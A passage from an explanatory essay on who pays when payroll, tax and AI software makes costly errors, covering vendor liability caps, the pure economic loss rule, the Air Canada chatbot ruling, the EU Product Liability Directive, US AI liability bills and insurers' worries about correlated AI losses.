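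In January 2024 the four claimants dropped their case for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for CSG and FAST each said their client would have won at trial. The payment was less than 1% of the state's $20 million settlement, but it averaged $45,000 per claimant. The contractors paid little in total because so few people were left in the case. At the same rate, 3,000 people would have received $135 million, although the contractors would surely have fought harder against a claim that large.

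### Why vendors often pay little

A vendor's first protection is its contract. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to roughly the past year's fees and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A client can also give up its claims against the vendor later, as Queensland did.

These terms bind only the parties who agreed to them. An underpaid nurse did not sign the vendor's contract with the hospital, so she might try to sue the vendor for negligence. She would then face a second obstacle, because her loss is purely economic. This means she lost money without suffering injury or damage to property, and many legal systems do not generally allow people to recover such losses in negligence.

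In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for damage to the metal in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that batch. The court refused the £1,767 in profit on four more batches that the factory could not process during the power cut, although the same careless act caused that loss. An employee who is short of pay has the same kind of loss as the refused £1,767, because it does not result from damage to their property.

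One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cause a huge number of people financial loss. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a New York case about careless auditors, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A fault in a national payroll program could create liability like this, though a payroll vendor at least knows whose pay it calculates.

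There are exceptions. Courts may hold an adviser liable for careless statements if the adviser knew that a particular person would rely on them. France also lets people recover pure economic loss much more freely than England or Germany does. A customer who deals directly with the vendor can claim under the contract, subject to its limits.

Even a good claim may be too small to bring. If a lawyer charges $5,000 to recover $700, few people will sue except on principle.

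### Class actions and employers' duties

A class action spreads the legal costs over the whole group. The 433,000 people with unlawful Robodebts could not realistically have brought separate cases for compensation. But a court has to accept that the claims are similar enough to be heard together, and in *Cahoo* it did not. Lawyers and funders also take a share of what the group wins.

Employees have another advantage, because employment law gives them a claim against their employer even when an outside company ran the payroll. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, an employer that underpays overtime or the minimum wage owes the missing amount. It usually owes the same amount again, unless it proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying. The US tax authority also holds employers responsible for payroll taxes that an outside payroll company fails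 to pay. After a ransomware attack disabled the payroll and timekeeping company Kronos in December 2021, workers sued several of its clients over late and incorrect pay.

The employer can then try to recover the money from the vendor. Suppose a company with 200 employees pays a vendor $60 a year for each, or $12,000, and the contract limits liability to one year's fees. A fault cuts each employee's overtime pay by $500. The loss would fall as follows:

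| | If the employer owes only the missing pay | If it owes double |
|---|---|---|
| Employees receive | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Vendor contributes at most | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Employer bears at least | $88,000 | $188,000 |

These figures leave out the $100,000 the employer saved when it underpaid its staff. Counting that saving, the employer in the first column loses only the cost of finding and correcting the error, and the vendor might owe nothing.

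The employer's duty protects employees and gives the employer a reason to check the software. It does not help taxpayers who buy a program themselves, or benefit claimants, for whom the state is in the employer's position.

### The vendors' case for limits

Vendors can argue that limits on their liability keep software cheap. Suppose a payroll vendor serves 100,000 people at $60 each, or $6 million a year. Each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs everyone $500, or $50 million in total. On average the fault costs $500,000 a year, which the vendor could cover by raising the price to $65. But it would need the whole $50 million when the fault occurred. If it kept that amount in reserve and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the reserve would cost another $5 million a year, and the price would have to rise to about $115.

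A small vendor could not raise the reserve and might leave the market, which would push more employers towards the same few systems. A government or a large employer can bear a rare $50 million loss more easily. However, a vendor that risks only one year's fees has less reason to pay for testing. One compromise would be to limit the vendor's liability to several years' fees, with a higher limit for faults it knew about.

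Vendors also do not control what clients do with their products, as Canada's cuts to Phoenix showed. In Michigan, CSG had suggested rewording the questionnaire to make clear that the agency was investigating fraud and to state how much money was at stake, but the agency did not do so. It would be unfair to make vendors pay for the consequences of such client decisions, but this argument is much weaker when the vendor recommended the faulty rule, as CSG did with averaged earnings.

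### AI providers, deployers and users

AI often involves three parties: the model's provider, a deployer that builds the model into a product or uses it to make decisions, and a user or other person who relies on the result.

Suppose the 400,000 people in the earlier example, who lose $20 million through a model's wrong answer about a tax credit, are customers of a tax-preparation company that built its service on another firm's model. They have no contract with the model's provider, and their loss is purely economic. They do have a contract with the tax company, but a guarantee like Intuit's would return only the price of the software. If a court made the tax company repay all $20 million, and the company had paid the provider $3 million in the past year, a liability cap equal to one year's fees would leave the company with at least $17 million of the loss.

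A company cannot easily escape liability by blaming its chatbot. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and awarded him C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, one of the exceptions to the rule against recovering pure economic loss. Moffatt brought the case himself in a small claims tribunal, which few other passengers would have done for that amount.

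AI providers' terms resemble those of tax software. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 used the same $100 but counted only six months of payments. OpenAI also told users to check answers for accuracy and not to use them for decisions with a legal or material effect on a person, such as those about credit or employment. A benefits agency that ignored this instruction would have a weak claim against the company.

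OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all promised to defend their business customers against certain copyright claims. They have not made a comparable promise about wrong answers, which are far more common and harder to price.

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract.

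The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, however:

| Invented case | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A tax program overstates a family's tax by €700 | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A payroll program underpays a nurse for a year | No, for the same reason |
| A false debt notice from defective software causes a medically recognised psychiatric illness | Potentially, if the claimant can link the illness to the defect |
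| An AI agent deletes a user's family photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective and recovering or replacing them costs money |
| The same agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data had a professional use |

A wrong tax or pay calculation therefore falls outside the directive, whose preamble lists pure economic loss among the types of damage that do not trigger liability on their own. Victims must rely on national law, a contract or other EU rules. Data protection law, for example, lets people claim for financial losses, but only if the error also breached that law.

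The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made evidence easier to obtain in negligence claims over AI, but would not have created a general right to recover pure economic loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### American law and bills

State law mostly governs product liability in the United States, and most states restrict claims for purely financial loss. The AI cases that have gone furthest involve physical harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's suicide.

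AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or that it was foreseeable. The law rules out a defence like Air Canada's but does not create a new right to compensation.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by creating a federal product liability claim against AI developers. It would count financial injury as harm and restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Under such a law, the 400,000 taxpayers might be able to sue the model's provider together. The provider would then face the same problem as the payroll vendor with the $50 million fault.

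### Why insurers worry about one model

Insurance normally solves this kind of problem by pooling risks. Suppose an insurer sells each of 1,000 companies $1 million of cover against AI errors, and each company has a 1% chance of making a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, a fund of $20 million will fall short in only about one year in 700.

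If all 1,000 companies use the same model, so that any fault hits them all at once, the insurer owes $1 billion in one year out of a hundred, on average. That is fifty times the fund and equal to 100 years of premiums at $10,000 per company. Selling more policies makes this worse, because each new customer adds to the same possible loss.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

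In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. That insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would rarely have paid for a wrong tax calculation. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an exclusion that is more relevant to tax and payroll firms. It applies to almost any use of AI and is designed for policies that include professional liability, the insurance that pays when a firm's mistake costs a client money.

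Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a model performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy could cover a decline like Claude's in August 2025, but it might not cover an error the model had made from the start, because its performance would not have fallen.

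An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any one fault. With a $50 million limit, each of the 1,000 companies would receive $50,000 towards its $1 million loss. The insurer can also cover customers who use different models. With 200 companies on each of five models, a fault in one model would cost $200 million instead of $1 billion, but only if the other four did not have the same fault.
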